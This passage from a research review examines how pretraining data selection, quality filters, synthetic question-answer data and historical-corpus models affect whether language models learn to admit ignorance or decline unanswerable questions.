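| K2-V2 | None stated | Answers and comments | Apparently kept |

The strict rule removes most of the text from Stack Exchange. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports 1.26 billion tokens after filtering a copy made in September 2024. The web page for *TxT360*, the corpus K2-V2 builds on, lists 27.76 billion tokens from an older copy, about 22 times as many.

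The question about the half-remembered story would therefore be missing from the Pile and from OLMo 2's selection. K2-V2 keeps it, but a model might not learn much from it. If nobody replied, the text stops after the question, and a model learns that some questions are followed by the end of a document. *stackexchange-all*, a dataset that the user raj2708 uploaded in 2026, also keeps unanswered questions as standalone texts.

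Unanswered questions are often answerable. Nie and colleagues first narrowed their three million questions to 33,916 that were at least two years old, had many views and upvotes by their site's standards, and still had no answers. OpenAI's o4-mini then estimated that an expert would have, on average, a 77.8% chance of solving one of these. This is only a model's estimate, but it suggests that even popular questions often go unanswered because the right person never saw them. If corpus builders added "nobody knows" after every unanswered question, many of those statements would be false.

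Omitting comments may matter more than omitting questions. On Stack Exchange, people who need more information before they can answer are supposed to ask for it in a comment, for example by asking roughly when the person read the story. Such a request is an abstention in response to a question that calls for one. The Pile includes only questions and answers, while K2-V2 also keeps comments. The two corpora may therefore differ more in how they show people handling incomplete questions than their vote thresholds suggest.

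Builders of smaller datasets sometimes delete unresolved exchanges on purpose. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) took multiple-choice questions from an expert discussion forum for use in reinforcement learning. It removed about 180 entries that had no clear answer, including those where the extracted answer was "No answer" or "unanswered", because they had "no informative value due to lack of resolution". It also removed vague pleas for help. The deleted entries were few compared with the 3,332 questions in the final set, but they were the ones that could have shown a model when to abstain. Removing them makes sense for a multiple-choice test, since they had no correct option to reward.

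### How quality filters choose web pages

Most web pages have no votes to filter by, so The Pile's builders used Reddit votes for one of their sources. They collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and removed those whose links scored less than three in total. Later builders mostly use classifiers, small models that score every page.

To train one, builders collect positive examples of the text they want and negative examples, often random web pages. The classifier learns to tell them apart, scores the whole crawl, and the builders keep the pages above a threshold. If the two sets are the same size, the best possible score for a page of type x is

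$$s(x) = \frac{P(x)}{P(x) + N(x)}$$

where P(x) and N(x) are the shares of positive and negative examples that are of this type. Suppose that pages which raise a question and leave it open make up 1% of random web pages but only 0.1% of the positive examples. They then score 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, and fall below any likely threshold. If they made up 2% of the positive examples, they would score 67%. No one has to intend to remove such pages, because their score depends only on how common they are among the examples.

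The classifier used to select text for DCLM-Baseline, a 2024 web corpus, was trained on two kinds of positive example, instruction data, which pairs requests with helpful responses, and posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, where people ask for simple explanations. Instruction data probably contains few open questions. The forum is harder to judge, because people often ask questions like why we yawn, and a good reply may begin by saying that scientists aren't sure. The classifier could therefore favor some admissions of ignorance, at least when a clear explanation follows. It is less likely to favor a thread where three people fail to identify a story.

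Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, selected pages for educational value instead. Trelis explains in *Fineweb* that Meta's Llama 3 70B scored samples of text from 0 to 5, and only documents scoring at least 3 went into FineWeb-Edu. The stricter of its two versions has 1.3 trillion tokens. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* reports that FineWeb-Edu outperformed all other openly accessible web datasets on several educational benchmarks, including the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Builders can also combine filters. For mid-training, OLMo 2's developers used web pages that ranked in the top 7% by DCLM's classifier and scored at least 2 for educational value.

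Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe in *GAPERON* how they built a quality filter for French and English text. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 500,000 web documents as low, medium or high quality, based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness. They then trained a much smaller model to predict the labels. On 10,000 test documents, its labels matched Llama's 81% of the time, and it rated only 32 of the 2,493 high-quality documents as low. It rated 1.9 trillion of 4.7 trillion English tokens as high quality, and the builders selected 651 billion of these.

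Under these criteria, admitting ignorance should count toward a page's accuracy, but a page without an answer will probably seem less deep and less useful. The classifier reads at most the first 512 tokens of each document. That covers most of a typical web page, but in a long forum thread it may not reach the point where someone gives an answer or everyone gives up. When it doesn't, the filter can't select directly for whether the question was resolved.

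Godey and colleagues also found that the neural filters used to select web text tend to give leaked benchmark questions very high scores. Filtering can then increase the share of test questions in a corpus, which inflates a model's results. Benchmark questions nearly always come with a correct answer, so the filters might favor answered questions in general. They may instead be responding to the subject matter, since many benchmarks resemble school exams and some filters look for educational text. Comparing the scores of exam questions that have answers with those of similar questions that don't would separate the two explanations.

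Some filters select for answerability directly. For *IMU-1* (2026), a small model trained on 72 billion tokens, the builders had a language model pick out passages with verifiable factual claims that would suit yes/no questions. They trained a classifier on those passages, used it to label the rest of the corpus, and put the selected text into the last stage of training. Such a filter is unlikely to select a passage explaining that historians disagree about an event, even if the passage is accurate and well written.

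Builders have good reason to use classifiers despite these risks. The makers of TxT360 filtered web pages only by fixed rules. Their *Comparison with DCLM-baseline* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model scored about 36 on MMLU after training on roughly 800 billion tokens of the classifier-filtered DCLM-Baseline. The same model trained on TxT360 scored closer to 25, the score expected from random guessing. The two corpora did about equally well on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages.

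### Questions written to have answers

Builders now add synthetic questions and answers. Microsoft's phi models, which began with phi-1 in 2023, trained partly on textbooks and exercises that a larger model had written. Textbook exercises are written to be solved, so nearly all of them have answers. For phi-4, in 2024, Microsoft also collected real questions from forums and websites and had a model answer each one several times. It discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too difficult or ambiguous if the answers were entirely inconsistent. The second rule removes many of the questions that a model should decline to answer, though Microsoft trained phi-4 to decline some questions during post-training.

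For K2-V2, the K2 Team used a simpler method on a much larger scale. They had a small model, Mistral 7B Instruct, write questions and answers about web documents, and appended them to each document. Someone who writes a question while looking at the answer is unlikely to ask anything the document doesn't answer, and the same is probably true of a model. The average document grew from about 1,200 words to 1,600, so roughly a quarter of the text consists of generated pairs. Given the proportions in the training mix, these pairs make up about 4% of everything K2-V2 trained on, or eight times as much as all of Stack Exchange.

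The K2 Team had another model check the pairs for 8,000 documents. On average, the passage fully supported over 95% of the pairs in a document. In a manual check, the team found that the low-quality pairs tended to have vague questions, such as "what is this used for", and made-up answers. These pairs are worse for abstention than their small number suggests, because they show a model confident replies to questions that the available text can't answer, which is the behavior the hypothesis is meant to explain. Removing them would help, but replacing the made-up answers with "the text doesn't say" would keep the questions as examples of when to abstain.

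### K2-Horizon's pretraining data

*K2-Horizon*, from November 2026, describes a current corpus that combines these methods. Its natural text starts with K2-V2's sources, including Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, Hacker News, PG-19, court opinions and scientific papers. The K2 Team processed these as they had for K2-V2, so the Stack Exchange threads should still include comments. They then added two large web crawls, ClueWeb and HPLT, public datasets, and text in 17 languages.

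The team scored 7.75 billion web documents with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, a classifier trained on "Explain Like I'm Five", and a filter called PreSelect. Each of the three classifiers put a document into one of 20 buckets, numbered 0 to 19, and the document's highest bucket decided its quality tier.

| Quality tier | Buckets | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 980 | 14.5% |
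| Medium-high | 18 | 915 | 13.6% |
| Medium | 12–17 | 3,278 | 48.5% |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 1,141 | 16.9% |
| Low | 0–6 | 440 | 6.5% |

Taking the highest of the three scores lets more pages through the filter. A page that explains why an old problem is still unsolved might score low on FineWeb-Edu's standard of educational value but still reach the top tier because it reads like a good forum explanation. The thread about the half-remembered story would probably score low on all three. The team used the scores to build two training subsets, web-high and web-high-medium. It also used Nemotron-CC, a public web dataset, but discarded everything in it below medium-high quality.

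The team appended one to five questions to each web-high document of more than 300 words and used a program to compute the answers. The questions came from 11 templates and asked, for example, how many times the letter "g" occurs, which words appear exactly three times or which places the text mentions most often. The team included an instruction to use only the text above. Counting letters and words by program avoids the made-up facts found in some of K2-V2's pairs, but answers about names and places depend on software that can mislabel them.

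However, the program chose only among questions that applied to the document, so it presumably didn't generate questions about places for a text that names none. The builders could easily have added abstentions here without using a language model. A program that can list the words appearing exactly three times can also detect when there are none and write "No word appears exactly three times." Each abstention would then follow a question that the text can't answer in the form asked. But these examples would cover only a narrow range of questions, and it is unclear whether a model trained on them would also decline to name an unknown author.

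The team did not check most of its synthetic data for correctness. It had two models attempt about 250 million math problems and kept the wrong solutions, reasoning that a wrong answer is a small error at the end of thousands of useful tokens. But it removed solutions that didn't finish within 15,500 tokens, so the data could include a guess made within the limit but not an attempt that was still unfinished when it reached the limit. These rules would not remove a solution that ended with "I can't determine this", but models trained to solve problems probably wrote few of them.

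Another set contains 8.1 million dialogues in which a student model works on hard math problems while a teacher model asks guiding questions. The student can make a mistake and correct it, which ordinary solutions seldom show. But every problem had a reference answer, and the team kept only dialogues that the teacher ended, which it was supposed to do once the student's attempt was correct. A model can learn from these dialogues to doubt a first attempt, but not to leave some problems unsolved.

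The largest synthetic collection, at 3.18 trillion tokens, was made in a way that left more room for its texts to express doubt. The team started from real questions, many of them from Quora, and had a model write five deeper follow-up questions for each. They then retrieved eight documents per question and had another model write a text based on them, such as a legal memorandum, a lesson plan or an argument from first principles. Because the follow-up questions were written before the search, the retrieved documents must have failed to answer some of them. In those cases the second model could have written that the answer was missing or written as if it weren't, and only reading the texts would show which it usually did.

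The K2 Team compared three mixes of training text by their predicted average score on 13 benchmarks. The winning mix, which drew 36.8% of its tokens from web text, had a predicted score of 57.4 at the 32-billion-parameter scale, while a mix with more instruction-style data had 55.1. The benchmarks cover mathematics, code, common sense and general knowledge. One of them, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, but none tests whether it declines questions it can't answer. A mix that made the model much worse at declining could therefore have won if it raised the benchmark scores. The team left abstention to a later stage of training.

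The other comparisons of filters also leave out unanswerable questions. Godey and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered English web text, two on increasingly selective versions of it, and one on FineWeb-Edu. The most selective version and FineWeb-Edu produced the highest average scores across five benchmarks, which contain only questions with a correct answer. Testing the same four models on unanswerable questions would have shown whether stricter filtering makes a model less likely to abstain. Without such a test, the builders' records show where bias could enter but not how large it is.

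## How often corpora express doubt or leave questions open

No published study appears to have measured what share of the questions in a pretraining corpus are unanswerable, or how often such a question is followed by an admission of ignorance. Researchers have instead counted hedges such as "I think" and "maybe", web questions with no answer attached, and statements of ignorance in a small set of scientific papers. They found that writers express doubt fairly often. But most of the phrases they searched for introduce an answer, so a model that imitates them would learn to hedge its answers rather than abstain.

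### Hedges on Stack Exchange

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) put phrases such as "I think it's" or "We know it's" after trivia questions and had OpenAI's GPT-3 complete the sentence. Averaged over four sets of questions, the model was right 47% of the time after phrases of uncertainty and 40% of the time after phrases of certainty. To explain this odd result, they searched the Stack Exchange part of the Pile for five uncertain phrases and seven certain ones. The table gives occurrences per million words.

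| Phrase | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| "it should be" | 34.3 | 68.2 |
| "it could be", "it might be", "maybe it's" | 25.8 | 65.3 |
| **All uncertain phrases** | **222.3** | **436.2** |
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| "it must be" | 7.8 | 14.3 |
| Five others, such as "I'm sure" | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| **All certain phrases** | **279.6** | **103.7** |

People answering questions hedge about twice as often as people asking them. The pattern holds when "I think" is excluded, and also when "it should be" is excluded, since that phrase is often an instruction in programming answers. This counts against the idea that answers in a corpus are uniformly confident. The Pile's builders kept only answers with at least three upvotes, so readers evidently don't demand certainty.

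However, a model that has learned to write "I think" before a guess will still answer the question. It will tell a user that it thinks Orwell began *Tom Sawyer* in 1938. None of the twelve phrases is an admission of ignorance. Even the five hedges are rare, at about 64 per thousand answers, so at least 93% of answers contain none of them.

The finding about certainty is weaker, because it depends almost entirely on "I know". Without that phrase, the rate of certainty phrases is 34.4 per million words in questions and 34.7 in answers. People asking for help probably write "I know" mainly to say what they already understand, as in "I know how to open the file, but it comes out empty", which expresses no confidence about the answer. Zhou and colleagues also list "I'm sure" and "it must be" among the phrases that are less than half as common in answers, but by their own counts "I'm sure" is only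 slightly rarer there and "it must be" is almost twice as common.

### News, papers, forums and books

Stack Exchange is one site with its own conventions. Ulmer and colleagues compared a wider range of text, made up of 10,000 news articles, 1,000 arXiv papers, 50,000 Reddit comments and 500 books from Project Gutenberg. They gathered epistemic markers from earlier research, had chatbots suggest more, asked a linguist to check the list, and counted every match in the texts.

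Like the markers, the percentages writers used varied between kinds of text. "100%" was exceptionally common in news, where reporters often quote people who are absolutely certain. "50%" was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in arXiv papers. About 79% of whole-number percentages never occurred in the books, so a model would have to learn what a phrase like "85% sure" means from other text.

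Two studies suggest that popular writing expresses more doubt than scientific papers. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, matched 6,586 findings in paper abstracts with descriptions of the same findings in the news. A model they trained on human ratings of certainty scored the news versions as less certain. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) reports uncertainty in about 28% of sentences from popular articles and 20% from scientific ones. Those samples had fewer than 80 sentences each and the difference was not statistically significant, but a larger dataset had the same pattern, with 23% for Wikipedia and 17% for biomedical papers. If these results hold for web pages in general, the shift from papers to web pages since the Pile may not have reduced the amount of doubt in training text.

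Ulmer and colleagues also examined 10,000 examples from each of four datasets used to fine-tune assistants. Markers that strengthen a statement outnumbered those that weaken it in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. However, most markers in every dataset except Aya were neutral or ambiguous.

These counts are hard to interpret because the list is so broad. "Will", "should", "fact" and "evidence" all count as strengtheners, so "you should add the eggs" in a recipe counts as confident. "May" counts as a weakener, and the month of May would match too because the researchers converted everything to lower case. The surplus of strengtheners may therefore show only that assistants give a lot of advice. The list includes some real admissions of ignorance, such as "your guess is as good as mine", but not a plain "I don't know".

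### Do models copy the markers they read?

To see whether models use the markers that are common in corpora, Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models questions from several subjects in MMLU. They ranked the markers by frequency in the responses and in each corpus, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. Leaving out ties, this is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where C is the number of pairs of markers that come in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number that come in opposite orders. The values ran from 0.33 to 0.53, which means that the rankings agreed on between 67% and 77% of pairs. For percentages the correlation was weaker, from 0.06 to 0.47.

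Ulmer and colleagues caution that they don't know whether the models trained on these texts. There is also a simpler explanation for the correlation. Nearly all English writers use "may" more than "indisputably", so almost any two samples of English would give a positive τ. A ranking that matched the model's own training corpus more closely than other corpora would be better evidence of copying.

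*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) studied models with public training data, mainly versions of OLMo. Each model answered a question and then stated the probability that its answer was right. The researchers retrieved ten training documents that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a probability and the stated number. They estimated each document's influence by calculating how closely the change to the model from training on it would match the change from training on the model's own answer and stated confidence.

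For OLMo 2 13B, the pretraining documents about the subject had more influence in only 43% of comparisons, so its stated confidence seems to depend more on text that is merely about confidence. For the smaller OLMo 2 7B, documents about the subject had more influence in 53% of comparisons. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are noisy and sometimes fail to predict the effect of retraining. Because the results differ between two models from the same family, the evidence that models simply copy confident wording is weak.

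### Questions with no answer attached

*CCQA* (Huber, Aghajanyan and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to counting the unanswered questions on the web. The researchers searched 13 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most large corpora draw from, for pages whose owners had labeled questions and answers in the code to help search engines. They extracted about 130 million question-answer pairs, 55 million of them unique, and found that 5.9% of questions had no answer attached.

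This figure could overstate or understate the share of questions that are unanswerable. Many unanswered questions are answerable, as on Stack Exchange, while a reply of "no idea" counts as an answer. The labelled pages are also unusual. About 8% came from Stack Exchange, and hotel and holiday-rental sites were among the other large sources. Hotels that write their own lists of questions are unlikely to include ones they can't answer, and forums that don't label their threads are missing, so the share of unanswered questions on the whole web is probably higher.

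Huber and colleagues also checked 400 pairs by hand. They judged 86% of the questions answerable, meaning that each gave enough context for a perfect system to answer it correctly. The remaining 14% (with a margin of error of about three percentage points) included questions like "What languages do you speak?", which makes sense but has an answer that depends on who is asked.

All 400 questions came with answers, so in about one pair in seven, a reply follows a question that nobody could answer from its wording alone. The hotel's staff know which languages they speak, but a model trained on the pair gets only a definite answer to a question that lacks enough context. This supports the hypothesis more directly than any count of hedges. The effect may be smaller in an ordinary corpus, which keeps the rest of each page that Huber and colleagues removed. The hotel's name would usually appear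 nearby, though it helps only if the model has learned something about that hotel.

*CREPE*'s figure of 25% for questions with false premises came from annotators who read questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum together with the most upvoted comment. They marked a premise as false if the comment identified it as false. Every marked question in these threads therefore comes with a correction, which is what a model trained on them ought to learn. But the method can't measure how often a popular comment accepts a false premise, because the annotators would not have marked those questions.

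The share also varies with the source and the definition. *CREPE* puts it below 5% for Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, probably because its builders filtered the queries heavily. Another group found 10% on the same Reddit forum, because it didn't count partial corrections. Test sets don't show how common unanswerable questions normally are, because their builders choose the mix. In the test sets that Wen and colleagues list, between 10% and 100% of the questions are unanswerable.

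### Searching for "I don't know"

Anyone can now count how often a phrase occurs in several large corpora. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes one tool for this, infini-gram, which works on corpora such as the Pile. But there seems to be no published count of "I don't know" or "nobody knows" in a pretraining corpus.

An indirect comparison suggests that web text contains fewer phrases like "I don't know" than speech does. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of open corpora, gives "one of the", "a lot of" and "as well as" as typical of the most common three-word sequences in C4, a corpus of cleaned web pages. Linguistics Research Digest's *I don't know* (2013) reports that "I don't know" is the most frequent three-word phrase in spoken British and American English.

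The same article, however, describes Lynn Grant's study of recorded speech from Britain and New Zealand, which found that people say "I don't know" more often to convey a feeling or show how sure they are of a claim than to say that they lack information. Adding transcripts of conversation to a corpus would therefore raise the count of "I don't know" much more than the number of useful examples of admitting ignorance.

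The exact wording of a search can also greatly change the count. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) used infini-gram to look for 6,048 academic papers in two corpora. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, the average count in OLMo 2 32B's corpus was 661 with one form of query and 18 with another, and the study concludes that such counts don't reliably measure how prevalent a paper is. Even a search for "I don't know", which is simpler than a title and an author, can miss cases, because the apostrophe can be straight or curved and people also write "I do not know", "dunno" and "idk".

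Counting question marks would not work well as a way to count questions. *The Pile* (2021) reports that the most common long sequences in Common Crawl are rows of repeated characters used as decoration, and question marks are among those characters. Many real questions are also rhetorical. An advertiser who writes "Who doesn't love a bargain?" expects no reply, and a blogger who writes "So what went wrong?" is about to explain. Huber and colleagues believe that relying on site owners' labels excluded most rhetorical questions, but a search of raw text would include them all.

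### Doubt without a set phrase, and set phrases without doubt

Careful readers can recognize admissions of ignorance that a search would miss, but their count depends on what they define as an admission. For *Identifying and classifying goals for scientific knowledge*, Boguslav, Salem and colleagues (2021) had two annotators mark statements of missing or incomplete knowledge in 60 papers on prenatal nutrition. The annotators marked 3,852 of 7,304 sentences, or 53%. This broad definition includes statements that two things are associated, because the full relationship is still unknown. Only 191 of the marked words and phrases meant that something was wholly unknown, so they appeared in at most 2.6% of sentences. Another 310 introduced questions that the paper containing them set out to answer.

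Boguslav and colleagues distinguish hedging from admitting ignorance. A sentence saying a protein's function is "unknown to date" admits ignorance without a hedge, while one saying that effects "can be quite different" is hedged but admits no ignorance. The annotators collected 1,890 cues for ignorance and found that almost all of them also had uses that didn't express ignorance. Even "unknown" has such a use in statistics papers, where an "unknown parameter" is a quantity to estimate.

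Pei and Jurgens measured how well hedge words indicate the certainty of scientific findings. The number of hedges had a correlation of 0.55 with readers' ratings, so it accounted for about 30% of the variation. One of their examples, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", expresses strong doubt but contains no hedge from their list. A simple model that predicted the ratings from hedge words alone failed on new sentences, with a correlation of −0.02. A language model fine-tuned on whole sentences reached 0.63.

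Corrections of false premises are just as hard to find by searching. In a sample of 50 from *CREPE*, 32% contained no cue phrase. Most of the cues in the others were ordinary negations, as in "It's not being stored at all", and a list of epistemic markers that included "not" would match a large part of the corpus.

Polite wording can also make a corpus seem to express more doubt than its writers had. When Zhou and colleagues read samples of "I think" in Stack Exchange answers, they found 25 uses in which the writer was politely giving an instruction or correction, such as "I think you meant to write". These writers may have had no doubt. In questions, by contrast, writers used "I'm sure" 34 times to admit ignorance or to mark themselves as part of the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". Officials writing in Classical Chinese also declared their ignorance as a courtesy.

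"100%" was a particularly poor sign of certainty. After removing code, Zhou and colleagues read 50 uses of it from questions and 50 from answers. Of these, 22 expressed uncertainty, such as "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 expressed complete certainty. A search for "100% sure" that ignored the preceding word would count many of the uncertain uses as certain.

Fiction needs separate treatment, because a character who says "I don't know" may be lying and the author usually knows the answer. In *Speech bundles in the 19th century English novel*, Mahlberg et al. (2019) compared recurring phrases within quotation marks with recorded speech. Some were phrases that real speakers use, and others belonged to a single character. Isolating quoted text this way would let researchers count expressions of doubt in dialogue and narration separately, at least in books with consistent punctuation.

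A small study could avoid most of these problems. Researchers could draw questions at random from a corpus and have people judge whether each is answerable and whether the text that follows answers it, admits ignorance or does neither. If 5% of questions were unanswerable, a sample of about 1,800 would estimate that share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The sample would contain only about 90 unanswerable questions, though, so the estimated share of those followed by an admission of ignorance could be off by as much as ten points.

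## Models trained from scratch on restricted corpora

Counting phrases in a corpus doesn't show what a model learns from it. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing the hypothesis directly, by training a small model only on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. Writers of Classical Chinese often profess ignorance, and the model learned to do so too, but more often on familiar subjects than on unfamiliar ones. When asked about Bitcoin, for example, it wrote about ceremonial jade.

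### A model that has read only Classical Chinese

Chen and colleagues' corpus has 1.56 billion tokens from 15,687 texts, including histories, Buddhist sutras, Confucian classics and medical books, along with about 345,000 poems and a long chronicle. They removed every Latin letter and Arabic numeral. Their model has 318 million parameters and had no post-training, so its behavior when it lacks an answer comes from learning to predict this text.

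They first tested whether the model could tell real history from invented history. They wrote 92 openings about real events, 92 about invented events, and 92 that attach an invented action to a real event. They then measured the perplexity of each, which is how surprising the text is to the model. For a text of T tokens on which the model's loss is L, this is

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/T}$$

A perplexity of 31 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it had been choosing among 31 equally likely tokens.

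| Openings | Example | Mean perplexity | Compared with real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | The general Huo Qubing marched out of Longxi | 31.3 | 1.00 |
| Invented | Emperor Taizong ordered Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire | 74.7 | 2.39 |
| Half-invented | The poet Su Shi passed the imperial examination and presented the art of flying | 132.8 | 4.24 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has learned facts as well as grammar. It had not simply memorized the real openings, since none of the complete ones occurs more than once in the corpus, but parts of them are common. The phrase for Huo Qubing marching out of Longxi occurs 40 times, while the phrase for a campaign against the Arabs never does. The model may have learned little more than which names and actions usually go together.

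Perplexity is also a poor guide to whether a particular statement is true. The real and invented openings differed by only about one standard deviation, so many of their scores overlapped. A made-up report that a star fell on the capital and turned into a giant had a lower perplexity (21.7) than a report of Taizong's real campaign against the Turks (27.1), probably because omens are common in Chinese histories.

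The wording of a question can affect its surprise score more than the subject does. "What is the internet?" scored 4,304, while "Someone asked: what is artificial intelligence? The answer was:" scored 65, although the model's training text covered neither subject. If the model said it didn't know whenever a prompt scored high, it would often do so at the wrong time.

To check for expressions of doubt, Chen and colleagues sampled 30 to 50 responses to each prompt and counted phrases such as "do not know", "have not heard" and "some say". They repeated this on seven checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. On average, the rate of these phrases was 8.3% for familiar questions and 3.5% for unfamiliar ones. If the model had hedged because it lacked an answer, the rate would have been higher for unfamiliar questions.

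Chen and colleagues attribute this to the courtesy formula "this foolish minister does not know", which officials used to open confident answers. The model learned to use the phrase in the same way. It appears when a question resembles those officials were asked, and the corpus also helps the model answer such questions.

The model had no pattern to follow for questions about modern subjects, so it answered them in the style of whatever old texts they resembled. It described the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials regulating a manufacturing trial. When asked about Bitcoin, it described the jade that feudal lords presented at court, probably because the last character of the Chinese word for Bitcoin used to mean a ceremonial gift. Asked whether a cat could be emperor, it said yes and then discussed filial piety. That prompt ended with "The answer was:", which in old books is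 nearly always followed by an answer.

### GPT-2 and the Japanese models

Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on seven other models that had no post-training. Four were versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, trained on web pages linked from Reddit. The other three were Japanese models from the company rinna, trained on Wikipedia and other web text. The table gives the rate of doubtful phrases in each language, with the lowest and highest figures where there are several models.

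| Models | Parameters | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318 million | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 (four sizes) | 124 million to 1.56 billion | 2.7–5.7% | 3.7–4.7% |
| rinna (three sizes) | 110 million to 1.3 billion | 0–0.7% | 0–0.7% |

They take this as evidence that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model expresses doubt. On this view, the rinna models hardly ever hedge because hedging is rare in Wikipedia's text.

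This is plausible, but the Japanese evidence is limited. Each rinna model answered five familiar and five unfamiliar questions, 30 times each, so 0.7% is one response out of 150. The three models together produced three doubtful responses out of 900. The models also trained on CC-100, a large collection of ordinary web pages, so the encyclopedic style of Wikipedia may not be the reason.

Some of the prompts may have discouraged expressions of doubt. For example, the largest GPT-2 model completed "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people". Like "She was born on" in an obituary, this opening is very unlikely to be followed by an admission of ignorance. A direct question such as "How many people live on Mars?" would have given the model a better chance to abstain.

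The largest GPT-2 model also fits the conclusion less well than the others. It expressed doubt more often in response to unfamiliar questions (4.7% of responses) than familiar ones (2.7%), which is consistent with the conclusion, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 20 unfamiliar and 10 familiar questions, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

### Whether admitting ignorance needs explicit training

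Chen and colleagues argue that models do not learn to admit ignorance from language modeling alone and need an explicit training signal, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their data support a narrower claim, that a model won't learn when to admit ignorance from a corpus whose writers say they don't know out of politeness. The theory also predicts this, since a calibrated model reproduces admissions of ignorance where they occur in its corpus.

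Evidence for the broader claim would have to come from a model that failed to learn to admit ignorance even from a corpus whose writers consistently do so about a recognizable kind of subject. There is no reason to think any of these corpora is like that. The eight models represent only three corpora, which also differ in language, and Chen and colleagues used different questions and lists of phrases for each. Within a language, the gap in perplexity between real and invented history grew with model size, from 1.70 times in the smallest GPT-2 model to 2.51 times in the largest. The two smallest rinna models showed no such gap. Much larger models might therefore have a better signal to connect to the words "I don't know".

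The Chinese result is also less certain than its p-value of 0.023 suggests, because the seven checkpoints come from one training run and so resemble each other more than seven separately trained models would. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and call the difference suggestive.

They also call their method of counting phrases crude. "Some say" introduces a claim, and "did not know" may describe a general who walked into an ambush. Counts in English corpora have the same problem. A good response might explain that the thing in the question does not exist, yet contain none of the phrases on the list.

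The distinction between language modeling and explicit training is also blurred, because supervised fine-tuning on examples of abstention normally uses the same objective as pretraining and changes only the text. If such fine-tuning teaches a model to abstain, suitable text in the pretraining corpus might, in principle, do the same.

A better test of the scarcity hypothesis would be to train two models on the same Chinese texts, with admissions of ignorance removed from one model's copy. Chen and colleagues didn't make this comparison, so they can't say whether their model would have invented more or less without those admissions.

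### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Models trained only on old text can be asked about the many real things that appeared after that text was written, which is a cleaner test than asking about invented novels.

In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875, mostly British. They gave it modern words and studied what it wrote. For "computer", it described an enlarged right lung full of pus. For "internet", it wrote "the sea, and the sea is its great enemy". The researchers treat these invented answers as a way to study Victorian thought, and suggest that the model linked computers to lungs through calculation and disease statistics.

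A simpler explanation is that about 7% of the documents are medical, and a weak model may start writing a case report after almost any prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 continued the "computer" prompt with "running much more slowly than usual today", so the prompt was evidently the start of a sentence rather than a question, and neither model had much opportunity to abstain.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a much more capable model, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They also trained a twin, with the same architecture and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a corpus of modern web pages. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but about half of its lead disappeared when they removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930.

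The model talkie readily answers questions about the future. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that its answers described 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels, and called a second world war doubtful. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that one user got it to predict such a war for 1936, and to predict that the sun would have stopped shining by 1999. These replies are weak evidence of hallucination, because people in 1930 also speculated about the future when asked, but the contradictory answers about a war suggest that the model has no stable prediction about one.

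Talkie failed more clearly on a fact from before its cutoff. Highload's *Вінтажний чат-бот*, a Ukrainian article about the model, reports that it named the leader of the Nazi party as Hermann Josef von Hitler, born in 1870. Newspapers had written about Adolf Hitler, born in 1889, for years before 1931. Talkie had evidently learned the surname but made up the rest of the name and the birth year.

A person in 1930 could decline a question about 1950 because they would know what year it was, but talkie can't reliably identify the year. According to Futurism, Duvenaud said that the model can't yet introspect well enough to work out its own cutoff date. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie before its release, asked it 100 times what year it was and reports in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that the median answer was around 1860. It sometimes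 named Herbert Hoover as the current US president, and at other times James Buchanan, who left office in 1861.

These answers make sense for a model that predicts text from a whole century. Every document was current when it was written, and the model could not learn from any of them where the corpus ends. Writers' admissions of ignorance would not have supplied this information either. If a writer in 1860 says that nobody knows who will win the next election, a model trained on the whole century learns little from this about which questions it should decline to answer.

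### What the tests of historical events measured

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models more systematically. Their own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from books in Harvard's libraries. They took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and measured how surprising each event's description was to the models.

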